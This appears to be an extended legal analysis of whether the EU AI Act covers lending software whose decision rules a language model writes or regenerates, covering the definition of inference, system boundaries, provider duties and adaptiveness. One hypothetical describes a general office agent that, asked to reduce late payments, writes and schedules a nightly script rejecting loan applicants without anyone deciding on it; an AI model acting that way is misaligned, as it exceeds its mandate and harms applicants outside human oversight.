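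Recital 12 should preferably be read so that both its description of knowledge-based approaches and its exclusion of human-defined rules have some effect. A supporter of the wide reading might argue that the policy is encoded knowledge from which the generator infers, as in the knowledge-based approaches the recital describes. The OECD article does count rules and knowledge that people supply during development as input. But on this argument, any written rule becomes input for inference as soon as software turns it into code, and the exclusion covers almost nothing.

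### Rules that people did not define alone

The wide reading also has a logical gap. The legislators excluded systems whose rules people alone defined, but it doesn't follow that they included all the others. If a model chose some of a program's rules, that exclusion doesn't apply, but calling the program an AI system still requires showing that it, or something in its building phase, inferred.

Two of the Commission's exclusions are relevant here. The first, in paragraph 46, is for basic data processing, which the Commission describes as software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules and involves no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage" of its lifecycle. Version A doesn't fit that description if the generator derived its rules from old loans, because learning took place while Version A was being built and no human programmed the rules.

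In paragraph 48 the Commission excludes systems that use classical heuristics, or rules of thumb, because they apply predefined rules and don't learn from data. Its example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula. The lender's program also applies predefined rules, but if the generator took those rules from the loan file, paragraph 48 helps the lender little, because the rules were learned from data. If the generator only coded a policy, paragraph 48 fits better. So does paragraph 46, except that it requires humans to have programmed the rules.

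The recital's phrase about who "defined" the rules becomes harder to apply when people type all of the code but a model suggests one of the numbers in it. Suppose a credit manager shows a language model the loan file and asks which debt limit would have kept losses below 3%. The model suggests 36%, and the manager types that figure into a program that a colleague wrote by hand ten years ago.

What the person contributed is a better test than where the number came from or who typed the code. A manager who compares 36% with other limits and has reasons for adopting it has defined the rule, much as if a consultant had suggested it. Judging by the number's origin makes no sense, because the manager would then have turned an old program into an AI system by taking advice. Judging by who typed the code makes no sense either, because the lender could then avoid the Act by paying a clerk to copy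 out all 200 lines, even though the clerk would have defined nothing. How much review a person must do is a harder question, and it comes up every month in version B.

### Whether the wide reading covers too much

Language models write code for much more than lending. Pawlak and colleagues cite a count in which a single developer's coding agents wrote roughly 1.4 million lines in eight months. If code counted as inferring just because a model wrote it, a holiday calendar or a script that renames files would be an AI system when a model wrote it and ordinary software when a person typed the same lines. The other elements of the definition would exclude very little, since nearly all software runs by itself and affects some digital environment.

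The concern that the Act would cover "virtually all software" is older than coding agents. Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (2024) traces it to the first drafts. The legislators wrote in recital 12 that the definition should distinguish AI from simpler traditional software. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat that the Act does not cover every application or automated decision-making system. An interpretation that brought in a large share of new software would defeat the purpose of limiting the definition.

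Supporters of the wide reading can answer that it would hardly affect the maker of a calendar, who would have only the light AI literacy duty. The OECD also meant its definition to be inclusive, and accepts in its article that lawmakers may need further criteria to narrow it for a particular use. The AI Act does much of that narrowing through its risk categories. But this answer doesn't help with the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment. A short script that ranks job applicants by years of experience could attract the full set of high-risk duties or none, depending only on whether a person or a model wrote it.

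It would also be difficult to prove whether a model wrote the program, because code doesn't reliably show who wrote it. A programmer may accept a model's suggestions for 60 of the 200 lines and later rewrite half of those. An authority that had only the finished program couldn't classify it. The law could still distinguish programs by origin, as it sometimes does with other identical things. Copying a text can infringe copyright, for instance, while writing the same text independently does not. But the lender would need records of how its program was written.

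The wide reading is much easier to defend if it covers only programs whose decision rules the generator derived from data. Most model-written software does what a person asked for, so the Act would not cover calendars, file scripts or code that was only compiled. It would cover the exported tree and the version A program with rules from old loans. Neither the legislators nor the Commission has stated this limit, but it fits recital 12 better than the alternatives. Coverage would then depend on what the generator was given, so the lender's records must include those inputs.

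### The Commission's examples

The Commission's examples don't follow a consistent principle, which makes them less useful to the lender. Data Protection Report found no obvious logic behind the examples in the February 2025 version of the guidelines (European Commission, 2025). It attributed the problem to recital 12, which excludes rules that people alone define but includes logic-based systems, whose rules people usually define. The Commission repeated the contradiction in its guidelines. Paragraph 39 includes expert systems, which apply rules taken from specialists' knowledge, but paragraph 48 excludes rule-based heuristics. Both passages are still in the July 2025 version.

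Data Protection Report suggests that the Commission may really be distinguishing basic rules from complex ones, whether or not people wrote them. On that view, the lender's 200 lines would probably be outside the Act, and it would not matter that a model generated them.

The July text is also inconsistent about medical expert systems. The Commission presents early ones for diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but in paragraph 55 it calls certain medical expert systems "non-AI". Its treatment of chess is also hard to reconcile with the OECD article, which attributes complex reasoning to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue even though engineers gave it the rules of the game. Deep Blue relied on the kind of search that the Commission excludes.

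Paragraph 39 creates a further difficulty for the lender. If an AI system can consist of rules that experts supplied, even a handwritten version of the loan program might qualify. The lender's best answer is that a typical expert system keeps its rules in a separate store and uses a general inference engine to work out which to apply and how to combine them, while the loan program has no such engine and runs through its rules in a fixed order. The Commission mentions inference engines in paragraph 39, but it doesn't say that a system needs one.

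Conventus Law's *EU*, a note by lawyers at Linklaters, objects to the Commission's use of "logic-based" approaches to separate AI from other software, because "All computer programs use logic." The lawyers think it is impossible to draw a clear line between a protein-folding model such as AlphaFold and an arcade game such as Frogger. They also criticise the Commission for excluding methods that have been in use for many years on that basis, which they don't regard as a principled test.

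They still doubt that the vagueness matters much in practice, because the heavily regulated uses will often need technology that is obviously AI. The lender is a counterexample, since consumer credit is a high-risk use and 200 lines of if-then rules are enough to decide applications. The legislators also expected some high-risk systems to be developed without training a model. Under Article 10(6), as the European Parliament and Council reworded it this summer, the developers of such systems have to apply the data-quality rules only to their testing data. So the lack of a trained model in the lender's program doesn't settle whether the program counts as AI.

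### Who can settle the question

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so only the Court of Justice can settle which reading is right. Taken alone, the Commission's advice to judge a system by its architecture and functionality favours the narrow reading, because neither includes who wrote the program. But the Commission also tells providers to consider all seven elements of the definition, and its account of inference includes the building phase.

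Two Bulgarian cases have brought the AI Act before the Court. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, believes they are the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. In one, a mobile operator is suing a customer over unpaid charges. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions from the Bulgarian court. Many of them concern a consumer's right to learn how software calculated an invoice, and none concerns the meaning of "infers".

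The other case comes closer to this question. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists it as pending and describes a dispute between two insurers in which an expert used software to prepare a report for the court. The Bulgarian judges ask whether a high-risk AI system can include a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". If the Court of Justice held that automated outcomes are not enough, it might have to explain what else a system needs to qualify.

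It could also avoid the issue. The relevant point of Annex III covers systems that courts use, or that others use on their behalf, to research and apply the law. EU Law Radar points out that, on a literal reading, an expert's calculation software isn't one of them. The lender may therefore have to classify its program before December 2027 without a judgment on inference.

Whether the monthly rewriting matters depends on which reading is correct, and the Court has not yet ruled on that. On the wide reading, version A is an AI system from the day the lender installs it, so the rewriting does not change whether the Act applies. On the narrow reading, version A is ordinary software, but the rewriting can bring the lender's system under the Act if the generator is part of that system, because the system then derives a new algorithm from repayment data every month.

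## Whether the generator is part of the deployed system

On the narrow reading, the answer depends on whether the lender's system includes the generator. If the system is only the running program, versions A, B and C are alike. If it includes the generator, versions B and C contain a component that plainly infers, and they fit the wording of Article 3(1) at least as well as a trained spam filter does.

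Having a model somewhere in the product would not be enough to make the lending program an AI system. If the lender's website had a chatbot that explained the application form, the chatbot would be an AI system, but it would have no effect on who gets a loan. The generator does affect who gets a loan, because it writes the rules that the program applies.

### What the Act says about components

The Act has no rule for deciding what counts as part of an AI system. Under recital 97, models are components of AI systems and need further components, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. The recital doesn't help to decide whether a particular model is part of a particular system. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission refers to the hardware and software components that "enable the AI system to function". The generator in version D fits that phrase, because without it no applicant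 would get an answer. Version C is less clear, because its program works for a month at a time without the generator.

The European Commission takes a similar approach to agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that an agent typically contains at least a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission calls this thinking "only preliminary". MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that these views prompted questions about whether agents always meet the Act's definition.

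Legal scholars also divide agents into parts. In *AI Agents under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, the model and the agent. They advise providers to start by listing the agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and to focus less on its architecture. For version C, that list would have to include the generator's power to replace the lending program. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg want oversight to move towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. The nearest equivalent in version C is the software that starts the generator each month, runs the admission test and installs the result.

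Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more critical in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems "can be meaningfully bounded at deployment", which is hard with agents that plan and adapt. Version C poses the same problem with much simpler software. On the day of installation, the lender can completely describe the first program but not the programs that will replace it.

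The Commission comes closest to a boundary rule in its draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk classification. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the draft, several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission would assess split architectures as a whole, so providers couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a system up. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, describes the rule as covering "components" that jointly influence a decision. The wording matters to the lender because its generator is almost certainly an AI system but its program may not be. If the program isn't one, a rule that combines only AI systems would not cover it.

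Even on Horion's broader wording, the rule concerns the level of risk, which is assessed only once something counts as an AI system. Its purpose is still relevant here, because a lender could otherwise move the generator to a separate server and call everything else ordinary software. The rule may change before the Commission adopts it. BSA, a trade association of software companies, objects that tools with a narrow or preparatory task would lose their exemption once someone built them into a complex system.

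The European Commission has not addressed regenerated code in either its 2025 guidelines or its page on agents. Neither of the two Bulgarian cases before the Court of Justice concerns it. In the May 2026 draft, the Commission announced separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which may help. It also invited providers unsure about high-risk classification to consult its AI Act service desk and the national market surveillance authorities.

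### Four tests

The Act prescribes none of the following tests, but each identifies something that could make the generator part of the system.

1. Runtime call: does the system call a model to decide a case?
2. Dependence: if someone switched off the generator and changed nothing else, would the system still serve its stated purpose, and for how long?
3. Write access: can the generator's output reach production, meaning the live software that decides real applications, without a separate human act?
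4. Supply: does someone market the generator and the program, or put them into service, as one thing?

| | Runtime call | Dependence | Write access | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off generation (A) | No | Works without the generator until people decide to change the rules | No, staff install the program | No, only the program goes into service |
| Reviewed regeneration (B) | No | Works until the last approved rules are out of date | No, an officer approves each version | Unclear, since the generator may be only a drafting tool for staff |
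| Automatic regeneration (C) | No | Works until the rules are out of date, or until the first missed rewrite if regular updating is part of the purpose | Yes, once a version passes the admission test | Yes, if the lender sets up the generator, test and program as one service |
| Per-request generation (D) | Yes | Fails at the next application | Yes, unless a person reads each program first | Yes |

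The runtime call is the easiest of the four to check, because an auditor can see whether the live software contacts a model. But it doesn't distinguish version A from version C, whose generator can replace every rule overnight. The lender could also get around it. In version D, the model writes a program for each applicant. It could instead write 10,000 programs the night before, one for each likely combination of income, debt and job history. No model would run the next day, but applicants would face much the same rules.

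The test can also pick out the wrong model. If the fixed code uses a model to read payslips, as in the Code Factory design, that model is part of the system, but this doesn't show whether the model that wrote the code is also part of it.

The stated purpose largely determines whether version C depends on its generator. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the lender states in these documents only that the software decides consumer loan applications, version C can do that for some time without its generator. If the lender promises that the software will keep losses below 3% as the market changes, version C without its generator will fail to do so once the old rules stop predicting who repays.

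A lender could therefore understate its system's purpose to make the generator look dispensable. Under the European Commission's draft on high-risk classification, a provider similarly can't rely on a clause excluding high-risk uses if its examples and product positioning promote them. By the same reasoning, a lender that tells investors its rules learn from every month's repayments should not be able to describe the generator as optional in its technical file.

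Write access concerns who controls the live program. The lender can usually prove this from its deployment permissions, which list the accounts that may install new code. The test separates B from C, but it can be abused, since an officer could approve every proposal without reading it. The test does not settle what an approval must involve.

The supply test is closest to the Act's wording, because a provider's duties apply to systems it places on the market or puts into service, including for its own use. It is also the easiest test to manipulate, because a company can sell one product as two or sign two contracts for one service. Software built in-house may involve no sale, in which case the evidence would have to come from how the lender runs it, for example whether one team monitors the generator and the program together.

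### Harder cases

Suppose a vendor sells loan software that its engineers wrote by hand. They now use a coding assistant to write patches, but they review the patches and release every monthly update themselves. The software calls no model, and customers never receive the assistant. If the assistant disappeared, the engineers would write patches more slowly and the customers' software would keep working. Under all four tests, the assistant is not part of the product.

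Giving the assistant more freedom doesn't necessarily change this. Nannini and colleagues describe coding agents that write code, test it, add it to the company's code repository and deploy it to staging, a test copy of the live system. These agents still can't change the version customers use. If the vendor let them release updates directly, the answer to the write-access question would become yes, but the other three answers would stay the same.

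Suppose the lender in version C pays a contractor to run the generator. Every month the contractor's servers collect the repayment data and send back a new program, which goes live if it passes the lender's admission test. Supply is the only criterion that gives a different result here, because the lender operates the program but buys the rewriting as a service. If supply decided the question, the lender could take its system outside the Act by outsourcing part of it.

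Article 25(4) gives some support for looking past the contract. It covers outside suppliers of models, tools, services and processes that are "used or integrated in" a high-risk AI system, so one company's product can be part of another company's system. The word "used" helps this argument less, since it suggests a tool can serve a system without being part of it.

A third lender runs version C for a year, then retires the generator and keeps the December program, so from January the system has no model. On the narrow reading, it would stop being an AI system when the generator is switched off, even though the lender still refuses the same applicants under the same rules. This result makes some sense, because the rules can no longer change without anyone noticing. But any bad rule that the generator derived from the repayment data would still be in the program.

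The boundary tests can't account for that leftover rule, because they depend on the generator's current connection to the program. The program is now in the same position as a version A program with rules from old loans. Under the wide reading, it would still be covered.

The model that writes a skill library may or may not be part of the deployed system. If an agent picks a skill from the library for each loan application, the agent and the library together are an AI system, even if nobody edits the library. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three coupled elements in such systems: the model's own abilities, the surrounding software that gives it tools and permissions, and the code that the agent creates and revises as it works, including reusable skills.

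Staff can break that connection by exporting a skill. Suppose they take the script that calculates debt ratios and applies the 40% limit, and copy it to a scheduler, a program that starts jobs at fixed times. The script then runs every night on the day's applications without the agent, and the tests give the same results for it as for version A. But if the scheduler fetches the newest copy from the library each night, the agent's next edit is deployed automatically. A single configuration setting can therefore change whether the agent has write access to the deployed script, so the lender needs to keep a record of that setting.

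### Whether every automated pipeline would become an AI system

Including the generator could make the definition far too broad. Many software companies release changes through pipelines that test and install new code automatically. If a coding agent writes some of those changes, an online shop or a payroll service would seem to contain a generator just as version C does. The Act would reach much ordinary software, as it would on the wide reading. For example, a handwritten recruitment tool might become subject to the full set of duties because an agent fixes its display errors overnight.

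Requiring both write access and dependence would exclude most of these cases. The shop's agent has write access, but if it stopped tonight, the shop would still take orders tomorrow. Version C depends on its generator if the system's purpose includes keeping the rules in line with repayments. Version B may depend on its generator just as much, but the generator's changes reach the live program only through the officer.

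This reply has a weakness, because all software needs upkeep. An online shop eventually becomes unsafe without security patches, so if its owner has dismissed the engineers and relies on a coding agent, the shop depends on the agent too. The dependence test should therefore count only what the generator contributes to the results that the system exists to produce. A security patch doesn't change any prices or loan decisions. An agent that rewrites the shop's pricing rules each night from sales data does supply those results, so it is reasonable to treat it as part of an AI system. The shop would probably still face few duties, since setting ordinary retail prices isn't one of the uses listed in Annex III.

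Influence alone would also be too broad a test. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital that links four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates how risky an operation is, and the third uses that estimate to set the ward's alarm threshold. An update to the first can make the third less accurate, even though nobody has changed the third. Schnurr asks who should answer for the combined risk. But the first system only supplies an input to the third and can't rewrite its code, whereas the generator in version C replaces the program itself. The write access test would therefore treat the two hospital systems as separate.

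The narrow reading is most defensible if it treats a model as part of the system either when the system calls the model to decide a case, or when the model's output goes live without a separate human act and the system needs that output to keep producing the promised results. Version D would then be covered, and so would version C in most forms. Version A would not be, and neither would version B, provided that the officer's approval is a real decision. The case for covering version C is strongest where the generator derives rules from repayment data, and much weaker where it only turns each new edition of a written policy into code, as a compiler would.

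A court could still look only at whether the system calls a model while it runs, a test that is simpler and gives companies more certainty. The court would then have to accept that a lender can let a model rewrite its credit rules every night without having an AI system, as long as no model runs during the day.

### Who is the provider

If the lender's system includes the generator, the lender is the provider of the whole system, even if it pays a contractor to run the generator. If a software company sold the generator and program together under its own brand as a self-updating loan engine, the lender would be only the deployer, as it is with any scoring software it buys.

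According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces the text as amended this July, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition also covers general-purpose systems, so it could apply to a lender that starts with an ordinary coding assistant.

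Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruitment tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chat system's purpose, even though the chat system is technically the same. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) also warns that companies can become providers by using a general-purpose tool, or creating an agent, for a high-risk purpose.

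Version D is similar to the recruitment tool, since the lender directs a general model to deal with each applicant. In version A, the assistant's purpose hasn't changed, because the lender uses it to write code and its maker sells it for that. Version C again depends on whether the assistant is part of the system that evaluates creditworthiness. If it is, the lender has given it a high-risk purpose.

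The rule fits agents less well when nobody chooses the purpose. Suppose an employee asks a general office agent to reduce late payments, and the agent writes a script that rejects certain loan applicants and schedules it to run every night. The lender never decided to use the agent for credit scoring. Schnurr thinks that Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and that further guidance may be needed. He also warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into providers. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre. Members including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input on the series, though he takes full responsibility for the paper's conclusions.

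When Article 25 makes the lender the new provider, the original provider loses that role for the specific system but must still help the lender. Under the amended text, this includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A lender that builds on a coding assistant should therefore read the assistant's terms first, because its maker may owe the lender no help under this rule.

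Article 25(4) applies even when the lender was the provider from the start. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its outside suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The contractor that runs the generator would need such an agreement with the lender. It could cover access to the generator's prompts, its test results and a record of which model wrote each program.

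Suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A free testing framework would need no agreement under this rule, but a freely downloadable language model might. A lender whose program is ordinary software can't rely on the rule, because the duty exists only for high-risk AI systems.

### What stays with the model's provider

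The company that supplies the language model keeps its duties under Chapter V whether or not the model counts as part of the lender's system. As Nannini and colleagues explain, it must supply technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law in training and publish a summary of its training data. If its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, it must also evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The supplier doesn't become responsible for the lender's credit rules merely because its model wrote them. The lender must obtain the documentation meant for companies that build on the model and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management.

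Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that retrains a model becomes a model provider itself if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The lender does not meet this threshold in any of the four versions, because it puts repayment data and instructions into prompts and does no retraining.

This division of duties makes the lender depend on information from the model's provider. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between model providers, system providers and deployers. In version C, the model's provider may not know that its model is writing credit rules, and the lender may not know that the model has changed. If the provider replaces the model between the March and April rewrites, a different model will write April's rules even though the lender has changed nothing. The lender can use the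 written agreement under Article 25(4) to require advance notice of a replacement, and then test the new model before it writes a live program.

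## Whether rewriting code is adaptiveness

Under Article 3(1), an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Version C gets new rules every month, so it seems adaptive. Whether it counts as adaptive has little effect on whether the Act applies, but it affects what the lender must do if the Act applies.

### What the word means

Recital 12, in the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, links adaptiveness to "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". The Commission refers instead to a change in the system's behaviour in paragraph 22 of its guidelines, and adds that the adapted system may produce different results for the same inputs. For example, the lender's applicant at 38% was accepted in March and refused in April.

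A change in a system's answers counts as adaptiveness only if it comes from learning that takes place while the system is in use. A different answer is a sign of such learning but doesn't prove it. When version D treats two identical applicants differently, the model has learned nothing between the two applications.

According to the OECD's explanatory memorandum, as quoted in the OECD's article, adaptiveness usually concerns machine-learning systems that continue to evolve their models after initial development. Its examples are a speech recogniser that adjusts to one person's voice and a music service that adjusts to a listener's taste. The passage also mentions that training can happen once, periodically or continually, so a monthly schedule does not rule out calling version C adaptive.

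### Why an optional element still matters

Adaptiveness is optional, so a system can count as an AI system without learning anything after release, as the Commission confirms in paragraph 23. When the OECD added the word to its own definition, it called adaptiveness an additional characterisation of "an important group of AI systems", which implies that other AI systems lack it.

The lender therefore can't take version A outside the Act by showing that it never adapts, and version C doesn't become an AI system just because it adapts. If version C's system works out new rules from repayment data, it already meets the inference element, and also calling that activity adaptiveness doesn't strengthen the argument that the Act covers it.

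The Commission does rely on adaptation when it explains its exclusions. In paragraph 41, it says some systems fall outside the definition because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". In paragraph 48, it says classical heuristics may lack adaptability. A lender would find it harder to claim one of these exclusions for version C than for version A.

#### Feedback loops in lending

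Adaptiveness matters more once the lender has a high-risk AI system. Article 15(4) (European Commission, *Article 15*) has a rule for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

Version C could easily develop such a loop. Suppose the generator lowers the debt limit from 40% to 36% after a bad quarter. From then on, nobody between 36% and 40% gets a loan, so new repayment data don't cover them. If the stricter limit was a mistake, the generator receives no new evidence of it. The lender sees the borrowers it wrongly accepted, because they default, but not the applicants it wrongly refused. A generator set up only to reduce visible errors will therefore tend to tighten the rules. In Akhtyamov's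 simulated compliance screen, by contrast, the visible errors were mostly false alarms, and the weak check loosened the screen. The lender could limit the problem by approving a small random sample of applicants whom the rules would refuse and giving the generator their repayment records.

Recital 155, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also singles out systems that continue to learn and describes the provider's monitoring after release as a way to deal with their risks more quickly. Nannini and colleagues think that human oversight of such a system requires further documentation of whether the provider designed it to keep learning, whether the learning changes the deployed copy, and how the overseers' actions influence what it learns.

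According to the OECD article, regulators care about adaptiveness because later adaptation can invalidate an assurance about safety or performance that was sound on the day of release. The provider would need to give assurances for every future version, however the data might change, which is much harder than giving one for a fixed system. The article suggests that automated tests during adaptation can partly ease the problem, for example by checking that an initially fair system does not become biased. Version C's admission test could do this, but only if it checks for unfair treatment as well as losses.

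### Whether learning must change a model's weights

The generator in version C has the same weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) in April as in March, unless its supplier replaces the model. Only the 200 lines of code are different, so version C doesn't learn if learning means adjusting weights.

Article 3(29) gives this view some support. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it defines training data as data used for training a system by "fitting its learnable parameters". *Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) lists a "learning-and-memory myth" among four recurring errors in legal definitions of AI agents. The error is to treat stored memory as learning when the model's weights stay frozen. This is a fair criticism of saying that agents "learn" when they only look things up. A lender that archived its repayment records and never used them to change a rule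 would have a memory of this kind.

But the legal texts don't limit learning to neural networks. Recital 12 refers to a change in the system, and to deriving "models or algorithms, or both". Software that rebuilt a decision tree from new loans every month would be learning by any ordinary account, even though the tree has no neural weights. The tree's parameters are thresholds, such as the lender's 40% debt limit, and fitting them to data is training in the sense of Article 3(29). Nannini and colleagues treat in-context learning and document retrieval as leaving weights and architecture unchanged. But they also count a system that "modifies decision boundaries through online learning" as learning continuously, and the lender's debt limit is a decision boundary.

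Agent researchers also use a broader notion. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) defines an evolving agent as one that uses experience to update reusable parts of itself, which may be memory, skills, tools or model parameters. A stored record counts only if it is part of a cycle of updating and reuse. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) describes systems that keep their weights fixed but use feedback to revise their instructions, memory and control logic, then load the accepted revisions in later runs. Courts don't have to adopt these terms, but a precise description makes the mechanisms easier to judge.

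#### A fixed model that improves a program

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, tested a method called iterative policy synthesis. A frozen language model writes a program, software measures how well the program performs, and the model writes the next program from the old one and the measurements. The update formula is:

πₖ₊₁ = M(p, q(πₖ, Fₖˡ))

Here πₖ is the program's source code after round k, and πₖ₊₁ is its successor. M is the language model, which has no subscript because it doesn't change. The fixed instructions p describe the task. Fₖˡ is the feedback from running πₖ, and l indicates its level of detail. The function q combines the old code and the feedback into a prompt. In version C, πₖ would be March's lending program, Fₖˡ the repayment results and πₖ₊₁ April's program.

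Gallego used two simulated games. In one, Cleanup, ten players run the same program and collect apples, which regrow only if some players give up some reward to clean a river. The model wrote a first program and then had three rounds to improve it. Under sparse feedback, it received only the average reward per player. Under dense feedback, it also received four measures of how the group was doing, such as how equally the players shared the reward. Gallego repeated each set-up three times, with five random starting points for each evaluation.

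With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model, the group's total reward per step averaged 0.45 for the first programs, 1.79 after sparse feedback and 2.75 after dense feedback. The worst result after dense feedback was better than the best from a first program. It is less certain that dense feedback was better than sparse, because the two sets of results overlap and were almost the same in the other game. But the programs suggest that the model used the measurements and didn't just benefit from extra attempts. After dense feedback it wrote rules that sent more players to clean as pollution rose, while after sparse feedback it gave players fixed roles.

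Gallego's explanation is that different mistakes can produce the same average reward. In Cleanup, rewards fall when too few or too many players clean. A lender that gave its generator only the monthly profit would create the same ambiguity, since profit falls if the rules accept too many bad borrowers or reject too many good ones.

#### A library that learns from attempts

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, studied a library of written skills for an agent. Its update formula is:

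Lₘ₊₁ = Update(Lₘ, Dₘ)

Lₘ is version m of the library. Dₘ is the experience the agent has collected, stored as a set of records (x, τ, y), where x is the task, τ is the sequence of the agent's observations and actions, and y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. "Update" can add a skill, revise one or leave the library unchanged.

When attempts fail, a language model proposes new skills. Many skills have a checklist of observable behaviour, and the system looks for cases where the checklist and the outcome disagree. One checklist treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck. A successful attempt contained two identical actions in a row, so the system raised the threshold to three. The system accepts such a revision only if the new checklist predicts past outcomes at least as well as the old one on three statistical measures. The change from two to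 three resembles the lender's change from 40% to 36%, because in both cases results from use changed a number in a written rule.

Skill-V also trains the agent's weights while the library evolves, so its overall success rate can't separate learning stored in the weights from learning stored in the library. Ma and colleagues therefore froze the trained model and changed only the library. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the agent carries out through text, the model succeeded in 78.59% of attempts without skills, 88.99% with the initial library and 95.30% with the evolved one. The gain of 6.31 percentage points from the initial library to the evolved one is the best estimate of the effect of learning stored in the library. It may be somewhat too high, because the model had trained alongside the evolving library and may have adapted to it.

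Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, avoid this complication by keeping the model that performs the tasks frozen. A revised library replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a separate set of tasks. They report that their method outperformed other skill-evolution methods in most settings across four benchmarks.

The skills in both systems are mainly text, and Skill-V never runs code written by a model, so Gallego's programs are more like the lender's. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that a system with a frozen model can learn. They don't show adaptiveness in the legal sense, because the learning took place in simulations and training runs. Version C runs a similar loop after release, on real applicants.

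### The argument that versions B and C adapt

The argument has four steps:

1. A system is adaptive if it can learn in use and change its behaviour as a result.
2. After installation, the generator receives data about how the lender's loans have turned out, and works out new rules from them.
3. The new rules can give the same applicant a different answer.
4. The system therefore adapts, although no model's weights have changed.

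The second step makes the system adaptive only if the generator is part of the system. Under the boundary tests above, this is true of most forms of version C. If the officer in version B makes a real decision about each proposal, it is more accurate to say that the lender has learned than that the system has. If the officer approves every proposal without reading it, version B adapts in the same way as version C.

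#### The program is replaced and does not learn

One objection is that each month's program stays fixed. March's program has no learning mechanism, and April's is a different program that someone or something else wrote.

Retraining often works this way. A company that retrains a spam filter every night may install a new file of weights over the old one, and neither file changes by itself. If replacement ruled out adaptiveness, most periodic training would not count as adaptive, yet the OECD memorandum mentions periodic training in its passage on adaptiveness. It also doesn't matter whether the generator edits March's program or writes April's from scratch using the whole loan file, just as a filter can learn by continuing its earlier training or by starting again.

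The objection succeeds only if the lender's system consists of the 200 lines alone, because regeneration then happens to it from outside.

#### Ordinary updates also change outputs

Software companies often release updates that change what their software does. If a changed output were enough to make software adaptive, a payroll program would be adaptive whenever its maker corrected a mistake in the overtime calculation.

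The reply is that the source of the change matters. If the lender's analysts study defaults and lower the limit to 36%, people have done the learning, whereas if the generator derives that limit from the repayment data and the result goes live automatically, the learning has happened inside the system. The lender might describe the monthly rewrite in advance, which could make it a pre-determined change, but the new limit would still come from learning.

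Repairs are harder to classify. Suppose the program crashes whenever the income field is blank, and the generator uses the error log to add a rule that sends such applications to staff. The generator has used experience from operation, and some applicants now get a different result. But if the lender's policy already required staff to handle incomplete applications, the repair only makes the program do what people had decided. If the policy didn't cover blank fields and the generator added a rule refusing those applicants because similar ones had defaulted, that rule would be learned.

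#### A changed statute is not data

Suppose that parliament caps debt payments at 35% of income for new consumer loans. The lender puts the cap in its specification, and the language model changes the limit in the code from 40% to 35%. The system now refuses an applicant at 38%, but it has learned nothing about borrowers. Regenerating code from a new specification isn't adaptiveness when the specification determines the new rule, even if a language model writes all the code and the new program goes live without an officer's involvement.

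Regenerating code from operating data is different because nobody has supplied the new rule. The lender could tell the two cases apart by keeping the specification fixed and running the generator on a different set of repayment records, perhaps from a year with fewer defaults. If the proposed limit changes with the records, the rule came from the data, but if it stays at 35%, the rule came from the specification. The lender would need to repeat each run several times because a model's answers vary.

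Many rewrites will both respond to a new rule and draw on data. A statute might require lenders to grant only "affordable" loans without giving a figure, and the generator might set the limit at 36% because repayment data shows more defaults above that level. The trigger for a rewrite is therefore a poor guide to whether the system learned.

Akhtyamov's simulation is another mixed case. People first encode the reinterpreted compliance rule, and software applies it to stored cases to compute the new correct answers. The engine then searches for a change to the screen that reproduces those answers. Akhtyamov calls this supervised "at the level of the rule" and autonomous at the level of the code and instructions the engine may edit. When he left the old answers in place, the gate rejected every proposed change because correct adaptations counted as mistakes, so the engine could not have derived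 the new rule from the old record.

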